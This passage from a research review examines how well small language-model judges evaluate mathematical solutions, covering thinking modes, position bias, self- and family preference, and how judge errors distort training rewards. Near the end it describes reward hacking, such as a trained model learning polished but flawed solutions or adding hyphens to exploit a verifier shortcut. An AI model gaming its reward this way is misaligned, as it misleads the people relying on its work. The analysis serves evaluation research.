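| Qwen3 4B | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.45 times |

Thinking adds about 20 points at every size, while going from 1.7B to 4B adds about 10. The 1.7B judge with thinking therefore beats the 4B judge without it. A study that ran the 1.7B model without thinking and the 4B model with it would find a 30-point gap, about a third of which comes from size.

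According to the paper's abstract, thinking less than doubles the computation, but that figure is the 4B model's average over all of RewardBench. On reasoning pairs, thinking takes 2.45 times as much computation, including what is needed to read the two responses. The computation for writing alone rises about sevenfold. Since models read a whole prompt at once but write one token at a time, the wait for a verdict probably grows by a factor of more than 2.45.

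The 1.7B judge with thinking is 10 points more accurate than the 4B judge without it, and needs about 24% more computation if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Other ways of helping the 4B judge worked less well. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 79.2% but took almost nine times the computation, and a vote over three verdicts raised it to 77.8%. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 85.7% with 1.55 times the computation, but in that case a stronger model did part of the work.

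Thinking also raised the 4B judge's position consistency, from 76.4% to 96.4% on a sample of the reasoning pairs. Together with the accuracies above, this implies that consistent accuracy, a stricter measure, rose from about 65% to 94%. With thinking, the judge was also harder to mislead. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the judge's consistency on reasoning pairs was 84.5% without thinking and 95.5% with it. They ran these tests only on the 4B model, so the results don't show whether a larger judge would resist such cues without thinking.

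A 4B judge that scores 96% has almost no room to improve, and many of the worse responses must be fairly easy to spot for it to score that high. Thinking also can't make a model reliable if it is too weak for the task. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the 0.6B model scored below 50% with or without thinking.

### A test in which thinking made no difference

In *JUDGEBOARD*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit with models from the same family. Their judges marked one solution at a time as correct or wrong. GPT-4o mini had written the solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and half of the solutions had wrong answers. Each cell below gives accuracy without reasoning mode, then with it.

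| Judge | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64.2% → 64.7% | 73.8% → 70.0% | 74.4% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4% → 59.0% | 63.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.8% → 64.7% | 69.2% → 70.8% | 71.1% → 72.2% |

Five scores rise, four fall, and the average change is close to zero. Each category has only 126 to 186 solutions, so even the largest change is about eight solutions.

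The prompt may explain part of the difference from Jayarao's result. It required every judge to write an evaluation before the verdict, so the judges without reasoning mode also wrote out some working. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Jayarao's 4B judge without thinking also seems to have written out some working. Its estimated writing cost was about 30% of its reading cost, far too much for a bare verdict. Both studies therefore compared short working with long working.

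Marking one solution at a time also allows a judge to be lenient. In reasoning mode, the 4B judge accepted about 97% of the correct algebra solutions but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. A judge that marks two solutions separately can accept both even if it is slightly less confident in one, but a judge that has to pick a winner must act on that difference. More reasoning could therefore improve a pairwise verdict without changing either single verdict. However, reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek-V3.2's grading of single proofs, so it can also help when solutions are marked one at a time.

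Mislabelled solutions are another possible cause. Even the best single judge in algebra, Qwen3 30B, accepted 43% of the solutions labelled wrong. Bi and colleagues attribute the low algebra scores to weak symbolic manipulation. But if some of those solutions were correct and just written in an unusual form, careful judges would lose marks for accepting them. Having judges assess the same solutions singly and in pairs, with and without reasoning mode, would help distinguish these explanations.

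#### A panel of small judges

Bi and colleagues had more success with a panel of copies of one model. Each copy received a different profile, such as a "deductive reasoner" or a "robust reasoner" told to verify every step. The copies judged the solution separately, criticised one another's reasoning, revised their verdicts and then voted.

With Qwen3 14B, the panel matched the best single judge, Qwen3 30B, in algebra (both scored 77.9%) and scored higher in number theory (93.9% against 90.8%) and in counting and probability (90.6% against 88.9%).

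The debate seems to matter more than the vote. A single 14B judge rejected 36.5% of the wrong solutions in number theory. If three such judges voted independently and each had that chance on every solution, their majority would reject only

3 × 0.365² × 0.635 + 0.365³ = 30%

of them. The panel rejected 87%. Perhaps a judge that tends to accept what it reads will still recognise an error once another judge points it out.

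The panel's win over a larger model is less impressive once computing is counted. A panel of three 14B judges that each give a verdict and then revise it makes six calls, using 14 billion parameters per token. Qwen3 30B makes one call and uses only 3.3 billion per token. With answers of equal length, the panel would need about 25 times as much computing. Naik and colleagues' 12-call ensemble had a similar advantage over single calls to frontier models. Using a panel also failed to help some other models, and Phi-4's accuracy fell in both algebra and number theory.

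### Training a judge to ignore the order

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7B-parameter judge, also called J4R, trained with a method designed to reduce position bias. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely.

1. Take a pair with one correct and one wrong solution, and write two prompts that show them in opposite orders.
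2. Have the judge write 16 assessments for each prompt, each ending in a verdict.
3. Give each assessment a reward of 1 if it picks the correct solution and 0 if it doesn't. Add 0.5 if the format is right and subtract 0.5 if it isn't.
4. Calculate each assessment's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others.
5. Adjust the model so that assessments with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in each case given the order the judge saw.

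The advantage of an assessment with reward R is

(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean for the same order) / (standard deviation for the same order)

The standard method, group relative policy optimisation, compares only assessments of the same prompt. Suppose a judge always picks the first solution and always gets the format right. With the solutions in one order, all 16 of its verdicts are right, and with the order swapped, all 16 are wrong. Every reward within an order is the same, so the standard method has no training signal. If verdicts from both orders are compared together, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Always picking the first solution is then rewarded in one order as much as it is penalised in the other, so only reasoning that responds to the solutions themselves can gain overall.

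Xu and colleagues trained J4R on 10,000 pairs built from MATH problems and logic questions, with labels based on final answers. One version started from CompassJudger-7B, which had already been trained as a judge, and another from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. They compared several training methods for the CompassJudger version on JudgeBench, pooling all subjects.

| Training | Consistent accuracy | Position consistency |
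|---|---|---|
| None beyond CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 68.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| Standard method, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Standard method, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| J4R method | 56.9% | 81.1% |

Training that links the two orders clearly helps, but it improved the judge's consistency more than its accuracy. If every verdict was valid, these figures imply that average accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. When the judge kept its preference after a swap, it was right 71% of the time before training and 70% after, so nearly all the gain came from fewer flips. These figures pool all subjects, and the pattern could be different for mathematics alone.

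### A 7B judge against 32B and 70B judges

To test judges on a wider range of reasoning, Xu and colleagues built ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs: 260 are mathematical, 598 require several steps of inference, 300 cover specialist subjects and 325 involve everyday reasoning. The mathematical pairs come from olympiad problems (184), the AIME competition (38) and multi-step arithmetic (38). As in JudgeBench, the pairs are drawn from GPT-4o's answers, though GPT-4.1 mini supplied additional mathematical pairs. The researchers chose answers of similar length so that judges would gain little by preferring longer ones. The labels again depend on final answers.

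The table shows consistent accuracy on three sets of mathematical pairs, where random guessing would score 25%. PPE is an older benchmark that uses answers from weaker models.

| Judge | PPE, MATH problems | JudgeBench mathematics | ReasoningJudgeBench mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, general-purpose | 48.6% | 44.6% | 33.9% |
| J4R 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 60.4% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| CompassJudger 7B | 57.3% | 73.2% | 50.4% |
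| J4R 7B, from CompassJudger | 64.4% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| CompassJudger 32B | 65.2% | 69.6% | 60.8% |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 70.0% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| RM-R1 14B | 72.9% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| RM-R1 32B | 79.0% | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Self-Taught 70B | 50.1% | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | – | 69.6% | – |
| o1 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 90.4% |

The better J4R judge beats Self-Taught 70B on all three sets, by 14 and 22 points on the two large ones, and is level with CompassJudger 32B. The 14B and 32B versions of RM-R1 both beat it on the two large sets. Like J4R, RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. It had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and it writes six to seven times as much as J4R before giving a verdict. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose size is undisclosed, is far ahead of all of them.

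On JudgeBench's 56 mathematical pairs, J4R judges one more pair correctly than EvalPlanner 70B and one fewer than the model it started from. The prompt can make a bigger difference. GPT-4o scored 57.1% on these pairs with Xu's prompt, while Tan and colleagues reported 75.0%, though the model version and the treatment of ties may account for part of the gap. J4R's training also included MATH problems, which probably helped it more in this table than it would on unfamiliar mathematics.

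Xu and colleagues also compared the judges at equal computing cost on all of JudgeBench. RM-R1 32B uses about 30 times as much computing per verdict as J4R, so they let J4R vote 30 times. J4R's accuracy rose from 56.9% with one vote to 64.1% with nine and 64.9% with 30. RM-R1 32B's accuracy with a single verdict was 54.3%. The comparison would be fairer if it also included other ways of using RM-R1's computing, such as several shorter assessments.

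### Why imitation helps least with reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example judgements, made the judge worse in Xu's comparison. This may be because the examples came from Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 38.8% overall on ReasoningJudgeBench, barely above the 37.7% of the 7B judge it was used to train.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, found a related limit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on judgements by GPT-4 and tested it on five categories of everyday tasks. They measured the gain in F1, a score that combines how many verdicts of each kind are right with how many the judge misses. Across the categories, the gain roughly followed

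gain in F1 points = 16.72 − 0.41 × (percentage of items that need reasoning)

On the fitted line, fine-tuning adds almost 17 points in a category where no items need reasoning, and nothing in one where about 41% of items do. The line explains 53% of the variation, but with only five categories, a pattern that strong could easily arise by chance. None of the categories is mathematical.

Judges that Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning had F1 scores of 72.1 at 3B and 75.1 at 7B on human-labelled pairs, compared with 66.1 and 68.0 for the fine-tuned judges. The 3B judge trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the fine-tuned 7B judge. At 7B, the gain over fine-tuning was larger in categories that involved more reasoning.

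The 7B judge's success didn't carry over to mathematics. It slightly outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on the everyday tasks, with an F1 of 75.1 against 72.5. But on the mathematical pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues found that it scored 20.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.2%. Repeated formatting failures account for some of that gap.

### How much of the difference is due to size?

Larger judges still do better when training and reasoning are held fixed. In Jayarao's results, going from 0.6B to 4B adds about 26 points with or without thinking. Among CompassJudger models, which share a training method, going from 7B to 32B adds 8 points on the PPE pairs and 10 on the mathematics in ReasoningJudgeBench.

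Xu and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on those ReasoningJudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.1 scored 33.9% at 8B, 38.1% at 70B and 55.0% at 405B. Qwen2.5 scored 33.9% at 7B and 48.5% at 72B, so a tenfold increase in size added about 15 points. J4R's training added 26 points to the 7B Qwen model.

At the scales tested here, a judge four times larger than another scores perhaps 10 points higher on mathematical pairs when both have the same training and reasoning mode. Thinking added about twice as much on RewardBench, and training added 12 to 26 points to the general-purpose 7B model. If a small judge trails one four times larger by 30 points, the gap is therefore mostly due to something other than size.

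## Do judges favour solutions from their own model family?

Raw counts overstate how much judges favour their own solutions and those of related models. In mathematics, most of the apparent favouritism disappears once researchers allow for how hard judges find it to spot errors, although large Qwen 2.5 judges are an exception. On open-ended questions, judges from four families each gave their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges did. The pairwise studies of mathematics test whether judges favour their own solutions (self-preference), so they give only indirect evidence on whether judges favour solutions by related models (own-family preference).

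### Warranted and harmful preference

A judge that often prefers its own solutions may simply be a good solver. The preference is warranted when its own solution is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of solutions, with one solution in each pair written by the judge and the other by another model. Exactly one solution in each pair is correct, and in 80 pairs it is the judge's own.

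| | Judge A prefers own | Judge A prefers other | Judge B prefers own | Judge B prefers other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution correct (80 pairs) | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Other solution correct (20 pairs) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| All pairs | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Judge A is right on 92 pairs and Judge B on 68. Judge B picks its own solution 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so its verdicts don't indicate which solution is correct. Anyone who doesn't know the correct solutions sees only the bottom row, which is the same for both judges. With essays or translations, researchers have to rely on the opinions of people or other models to fill in the other rows. This is much easier for mathematics problems with known answers, although checking only the final answer misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right result.

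### Judges comparing their own solutions with others

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own solutions with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. They used the 500 problems in MATH500, a subset of the MATH dataset. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and answered with a single letter for the first solution, the second or a tie. If a judge chose different solutions in the two orders, the result counted as a tie.

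The table's accuracy figures cover pairs with exactly one correct solution. The last column covers only the pairs where the judge's own solution was wrong. All figures are averages over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Prefers own, all pairs | Accuracy | Prefers own when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.7% | 54.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.5% | 82.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
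| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.3% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 52.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 66.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6% | 78.2% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 82.2% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 66.8% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 71.4% | 63.6% |

Better solvers were generally better judges, with a correlation of 0.795 between solving accuracy and judging accuracy. When only one solution in a pair was correct and a large judge preferred its own, it was nearly always right (97.3% of the time for Qwen 2.5 72B). Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' self-preference is mostly legitimate.

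That is true of the outcomes, but it doesn't show that the judges recognised the correct solution. Consider a judge that always picks its own solution. If it solves 80% of problems, its opponent solves 15%, and their successes are independent, then on pairs with one correct solution it is right

0.80 × 0.85 / (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 96%

of the time. If it solves only 40% of problems, the figure falls to 79%. Accuracy therefore rises with solving ability even for a judge that never reads the solutions, and so does the share of its preferences that are warranted. This may help explain why Qwen 2.5 72B beats the 14B model by almost 19 points here, when it trailed that model in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, where most solutions came from other models.

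Judges differ much less when the opponent is GPT-4o, which often succeeds where the judges fail. Accuracy then ranges from 56.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 76.4% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and Llama 3.1 scores 74.4% at both 8B and 70B. A weak judge may also benefit here from the tendency to favour stronger models.

#### When the judge's own solution is wrong

Chen and colleagues find that stronger models make fewer errors but are more likely to prefer their own solution when it is wrong (harmful preference). The table supports this for Qwen, where the rate of harmful preference rises from about 57% to 86%. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the rate is 33% for the 3B judge and 34% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B is much less prone to harmful preference than Gemma 2 9B, so family seems to matter more than size in this comparison.

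The 86% average is fragile. Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own wrong solution in 53% of cases against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral Small, and 100% against each of the other five opponents. Those five rates must be based on very few problems, because the model rarely fails on a problem that a weak model solves, but each counts as much in the average as the other two.

The published figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. The paper reports that Qwen 2.5 3B, when comparing its solutions with Gemma 2 2B's, preferred its own wrong solution in 71.4% of the relevant cases. It also reports that whenever this judge preferred its own solution in a pair with only one correct solution, its own was the correct one. These results can't both be true under the same scoring. The calculations may have treated ties differently, so the harmful rates are best read as rough comparisons.

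All five judges tested showed less harmful preference when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The last column below shows the results for versions of these judges trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | Verdict only | With short reasoning | R1-trained version, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
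| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The short reasoning averaged about 100 to 240 tokens, and the long reasoning about 800 to 1,500. The short reasoning produced nearly all the improvement for the 7B and 14B Qwen judges. The last column is harder to interpret because the R1-trained judges also wrote different solutions, and so made different mistakes.

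### Would the judge accept anyone's wrong solution?

A judge may prefer its own wrong solution because it makes the same mistake again when judging, rather than because it is biased. In that case, it might accept the same mistake from any other model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by swapping the judge's wrong solution for another model's. They take a problem on which the judge's solution is wrong and an opponent's is correct, and record the probability that the judge assigns to its own solution, averaged over both orders. They then replace its solution with a wrong one by a third model and ask again. If several models got the problem wrong, they average over them. The measure of bias is

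surplus = support for own wrong solution − support for another model's wrong solution

If a judge prefers its own wrong solutions 45% of the time and other models' wrong solutions 43% of the time, its surplus is 2 points. A judge that guesses picks wrong solutions 50% of the time regardless of which model wrote them, so it has no surplus, even though picking its own wrong solutions half the time can look like self-preference.

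The researchers applied this baseline to Chen's 11 judges on MATH500 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. "Own wrong" is the average support for the judge's own wrong solutions, and "cases" is the number of wrong solutions.

| Judge | MATH500: own wrong | Surplus (points) | Cases | MMLU: own wrong | Surplus (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 71 | 53.9% | +2.8 | 173 |
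| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | +9.4 | 29 | 52.8% | +10.3 | 111 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.7% | −2.8 | 28 | 60.0% | +12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.1% | +12.4 | 24 | 67.6% | +17.1 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 | 144 | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 | 35.5% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | −2.1 | 73 | 46.8% | +7.3 | 109 |
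| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.8% | −1.6 | 106 | 33.9% | −5.9 | 119 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | +1.4 | 99 | 43.2% | +0.9 | 123 |

On MATH500, measured self-preference falls by an average of 98.76%, which Roytburg and colleagues call a near-total collapse. The size of the fall varies widely between judges. It exceeds 100% for the seven judges with a negative surplus, which offsets smaller falls in the average, such as the 63% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

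The surpluses of the 32B and 72B Qwen judges are statistically significant. With 11 judges tested, there is a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and this could explain the 32B result (p = 0.019). The 72B result (p = 0.0004) is much harder to explain by luck, although it is based on only 20 cases.

On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges have a significant surplus, including all five Qwen models. The Qwen surplus rises steadily with size, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a persuasive style learned in training may explain it. Qwen 2.5 72B has almost the same surplus on MMLU and MATH500, so its self-preference is not obviously weaker in mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B has the largest surplus on MMLU but none on MATH500.

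#### How good is the baseline?

The baseline matches solutions by outcome, so both are wrong where the opponent is right, but it doesn't ensure that their errors are equally hard to spot. If a large model's mistake is subtler than a small model's, as it may be, even an unbiased judge would give the large model's solution more support.

Using only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy lowered the surplus of Qwen 2.5 72B from 12.8 points to 7.9, averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU. The 32B judge's surplus fell from 11.6 to 3.9, which is no larger than its standard error. Some of the apparent self-preference of large Qwen judges may therefore arise because their mistakes are harder to spot.

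The third model can also come from the judge's own family. If a judge favoured its whole family, comparing it with a related model would hide some of its bias, so excluding related models should raise the surplus. Excluding them shifted the average by only about 0.3 points, which is mild evidence against a strong family effect in these tests.

The baseline also complicates Chen's finding about reasoning. When the judges reasoned before their verdicts on MATH500, the surplus was 18.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.4 for the 14B judge, both larger than without reasoning. The averages with reasoning cover many more cases (148 for the 7B judge, compared with 29 without), so they don't show the effect of reasoning on the same mistakes. Still, reasoning could well help a judge reject wrong solutions in general without making it more even-handed.

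#### Does self-preference grow or shrink with size?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, report that larger judges are less biased, the opposite of the pattern among the Qwen judges above. Using open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, they measured how much higher a win rate each judge gave its own answers than a panel of three other models did. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 41.7 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version.

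Much of the small model's excess could come from guessing. A weak model that guesses gives itself 50% of the wins, so if a panel gives it 8%, the excess is 42 points without any favouritism. Using the swap baseline on the same kind of questions, Roytburg and colleagues found a surplus of −0.2 points at 0.5B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B.

The two measures also differ in scope, since the excess in *Beyond the Surface* covers all answers and the surplus covers only those judged worse than the opponent's. A large judge may favour its own bad answers and still have a small overall excess because it writes few of them.

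### Measuring preference for a whole family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested own-family preference directly with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, four judges, one from each family, compared all six pairings of the families in both orders, which gives

194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

The prompts were open-ended. At least eight must have been mathematical, since 78 came from MT-Bench, and 10 of that benchmark's 80 questions are on mathematics. But the study reports no separate results for mathematics, and its limitations section lists mathematics among the areas it didn't test.

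Whether a judge favours its own family over the others is a poor measure of bias, because it mainly reflects how good that family's answers are. The invented example below illustrates this. Each row is a judge, and each cell is the average share of comparisons that the judge awards to the family in that column.

| | Strong family's answers | Middle family's answers | Weak family's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
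| Strong family's judge | 69% | 48% | 33% |
| Middle family's judge | 63% | 54% | 33% |
| Weak family's judge | 63% | 48% | 39% |

Within its row, the strong family's judge gives its own family 69% and the other two an average of 40.5%, an apparent bias of 28.5 points. The same calculation gives 6 points for the middle family's judge and −16.5 for the weak family's, which appears biased against its own family.

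Comparing cells within a column holds the answers fixed and changes only the judge. The strong family's answers get 69% from their own judge and 63% from each of the others. The middle family's answers get 54% and 48%, and the weak family's get 39% and 33%. The gap is 6 points in each case, so all three judges are equally biased towards their own family.

In general, write the support that judge family j gives to candidate family c as

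P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the candidate family's strength and γ_jc is the particular affinity between judge and candidate. The strengths sum to zero, as do the affinities in every row and column. With four families, the row comparison for family f equals 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), while the column comparison equals 4/3 × γ_ff. Only the column comparison removes the family's strength.

In the real data, the row comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. It made Qwen look strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4). The column comparison gave these results:

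| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama figures differ by 3.3 because of rounding.) The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of analysis choices. The lift was positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is better established than its size.

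Judge size had no clear effect on the lift. Judges with 7B to 9B parameters had an average lift of 4.6 points, compared with 6.7 for the large judges. In a separate run at higher numerical precision on about a third of the prompts, the small judges' lift was 6.6 points.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) likewise found differences between model families after controlling for quality. GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also had the smallest lift in the pairwise study.

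#### Is the lift bias or a matter of taste?

Open-ended answers have no known correct verdict, so Awuni's team used human opinions as a check. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the estimated family effect. This makes it less likely that a hidden difference in quality distorted the estimate, but the annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48), so they could have missed smaller differences.

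Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own family. On average, judges gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. Familiarity isn't necessarily the cause, since a shared standard of good writing could make an answer more predictable and also lead the judge to prefer it.

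#### Reversals and the choice of panel

In the same study, judges named different winners on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two solutions was reversed, which is a reason for caution. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

A judge that tosses a coin each time reverses on half of pairs, so randomness alone can't explain a rate above 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses at a rate of q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to q ≈ 0.88.

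Awuni's team scored a pair as a tie if the judge reversed its preference when the solutions were swapped. This prevents position bias from being mistaken for family preference, but it also removes any family preference on those pairs. The average lift was 21.1 points on the pairs where the judge kept its preference. That figure overrepresents steadier judges such as Qwen, so it isn't a corrected estimate of the true effect.

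The choice of judges changed many results. Compared with a panel of all four families, the outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons when one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 22.1% when Qwen judged alone, and 58.3% when Gemma judged alone. Family preference doesn't account for all of these differences, because any change of judges would alter some close calls, and Gemma's figure largely reflects its tendency to choose the first answer.

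### Derivations with errors and proofs without them

When a derivation contains a checkable error, the main danger is that the judge will favour it because the judge or a closely related model wrote it. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs when neither solution comes from its family, and a 7-point lift for its own family's solutions carries over from open-ended questions to mathematics. The judge would be right on about 87% of pairs when the sound derivation came from its family and 73% when the flawed one did. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would still be 80%.

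When judges grade full proofs, researchers also have to separate family preference from general generosity. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven judges from different families grade proofs by five models on 272 university-level problems. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. A judge that is equally generous to every proof doesn't favour any family. It would show family preference if it were more generous to its own family's proofs than to other proofs, and other judges didn't share that difference.

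Harmful preference has no clear meaning when both proofs are correct. A Gemma judge may prefer Gemma's proofs more than other judges do, but that alone doesn't show which judges are mistaken. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out that an expert may want a short proof while a student needs the steps it leaves out. They therefore compare specific properties of correct proofs instead of asking which proof is better overall.

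To measure conciseness, the researchers have a model shorten each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, then divide the original length by the shortened length. They count one proof as more concise only if the scores differ by more than 10%. This leaves less room for family preference than asking a model which proof is more concise, and the researchers report that the results hold up when different models do the shortening. To compare how easy the arguments are to follow, however, they ask GPT-OSS-120B which proof is better. One of the models they compare is GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, so a family preference could affect the result if familiar writing seems easier to follow.

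Rewriting both proofs in the same style might reduce that risk. In *Beyond the Surface*, having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style cut the measured excess of the basic Llama 3.1 8B model from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Proofs need more care, because a model may silently repair a flawed proof while rewriting it, as some judges do while grading.

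## How does the choice of judge change the reward and the model trained on it?

A more accurate judge usually selects better derivations, and small differences in accuracy matter more as the number of candidates grows. There is much less evidence on how the choice of judge affects training. The best comparison of judges comes from outside mathematics, where models trained with larger judges took longer to start getting worse but still did eventually.

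### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest way to turn a pairwise verdict into a reward is to give the preferred solution 1 and the other 0. Suppose exactly one solution is correct and the judge picks it with probability q. The correct solution then has an expected reward of q. The flawed one earns 1 only when the judge errs, so its expected reward is 1 − q. The gap between them is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

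The gap is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Lowering the judge's accuracy q from 0.8 to 0.6 shrinks the gap by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to judges that accept or reject one solution at a time. If a judge accepts a share a of correct solutions and rejects a share r of flawed ones, the gap is a − (1 − r) = a + r − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives its effect on group relative policy optimisation, the standard method that Xu and colleagues modified to train J4R. The standard method divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the gap becomes J/σ.

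Dividing by σ makes a judge's errors more harmful when correct solutions are rare. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both correct and flawed solutions gives a normalised gap 60% as large as a perfect judge would. When only 5% are correct, this falls to 31%, because most of the rewarded solutions are flawed ones that the judge accepted by mistake.

Random errors slow learning down, but more comparisons can average them out. If the judge picks the better of two solutions with probability q, the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart with a given confidence is roughly proportional to 4q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)². This is about 1.8 at q = 0.8 and 24 at q = 0.6, so the weaker judge needs about 13 times as many comparisons.

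Systematic errors change what the model learns. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but on only 30% of pairs in which the flawed solution is unusually polished. If polished flawed solutions appear in a tenth of pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is still 84%. But on those pairs, the correct solution's average reward minus the flawed one's is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so the flawed solution gets the higher reward on average. Training would make polished flawed solutions more common, and further training would make the problem worse. A judge's preference for solutions from its own model family is also a systematic error, but if a single model writes all the solutions and each gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out.

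A judge can pick up such errors from its training data. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of over 5,000 machine-written proofs with human verdicts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests a crude rule on the corpus's test set: reject a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise accept it only if the proof contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 or Qwen3 8B. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A judge trained on these proofs could learn the same rule, and a model trained on that judge's verdicts could then raise its reward by adding hyphens.

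### Why small differences grow in selection

Best-of-n selection is harder for a judge than a single comparison. Suppose one of eight solutions is correct and a judge runs a knockout tournament. The correct solution has to win three rounds. If the judge picks it with probability q in each round and the errors are independent, it wins the tournament with probability q³.

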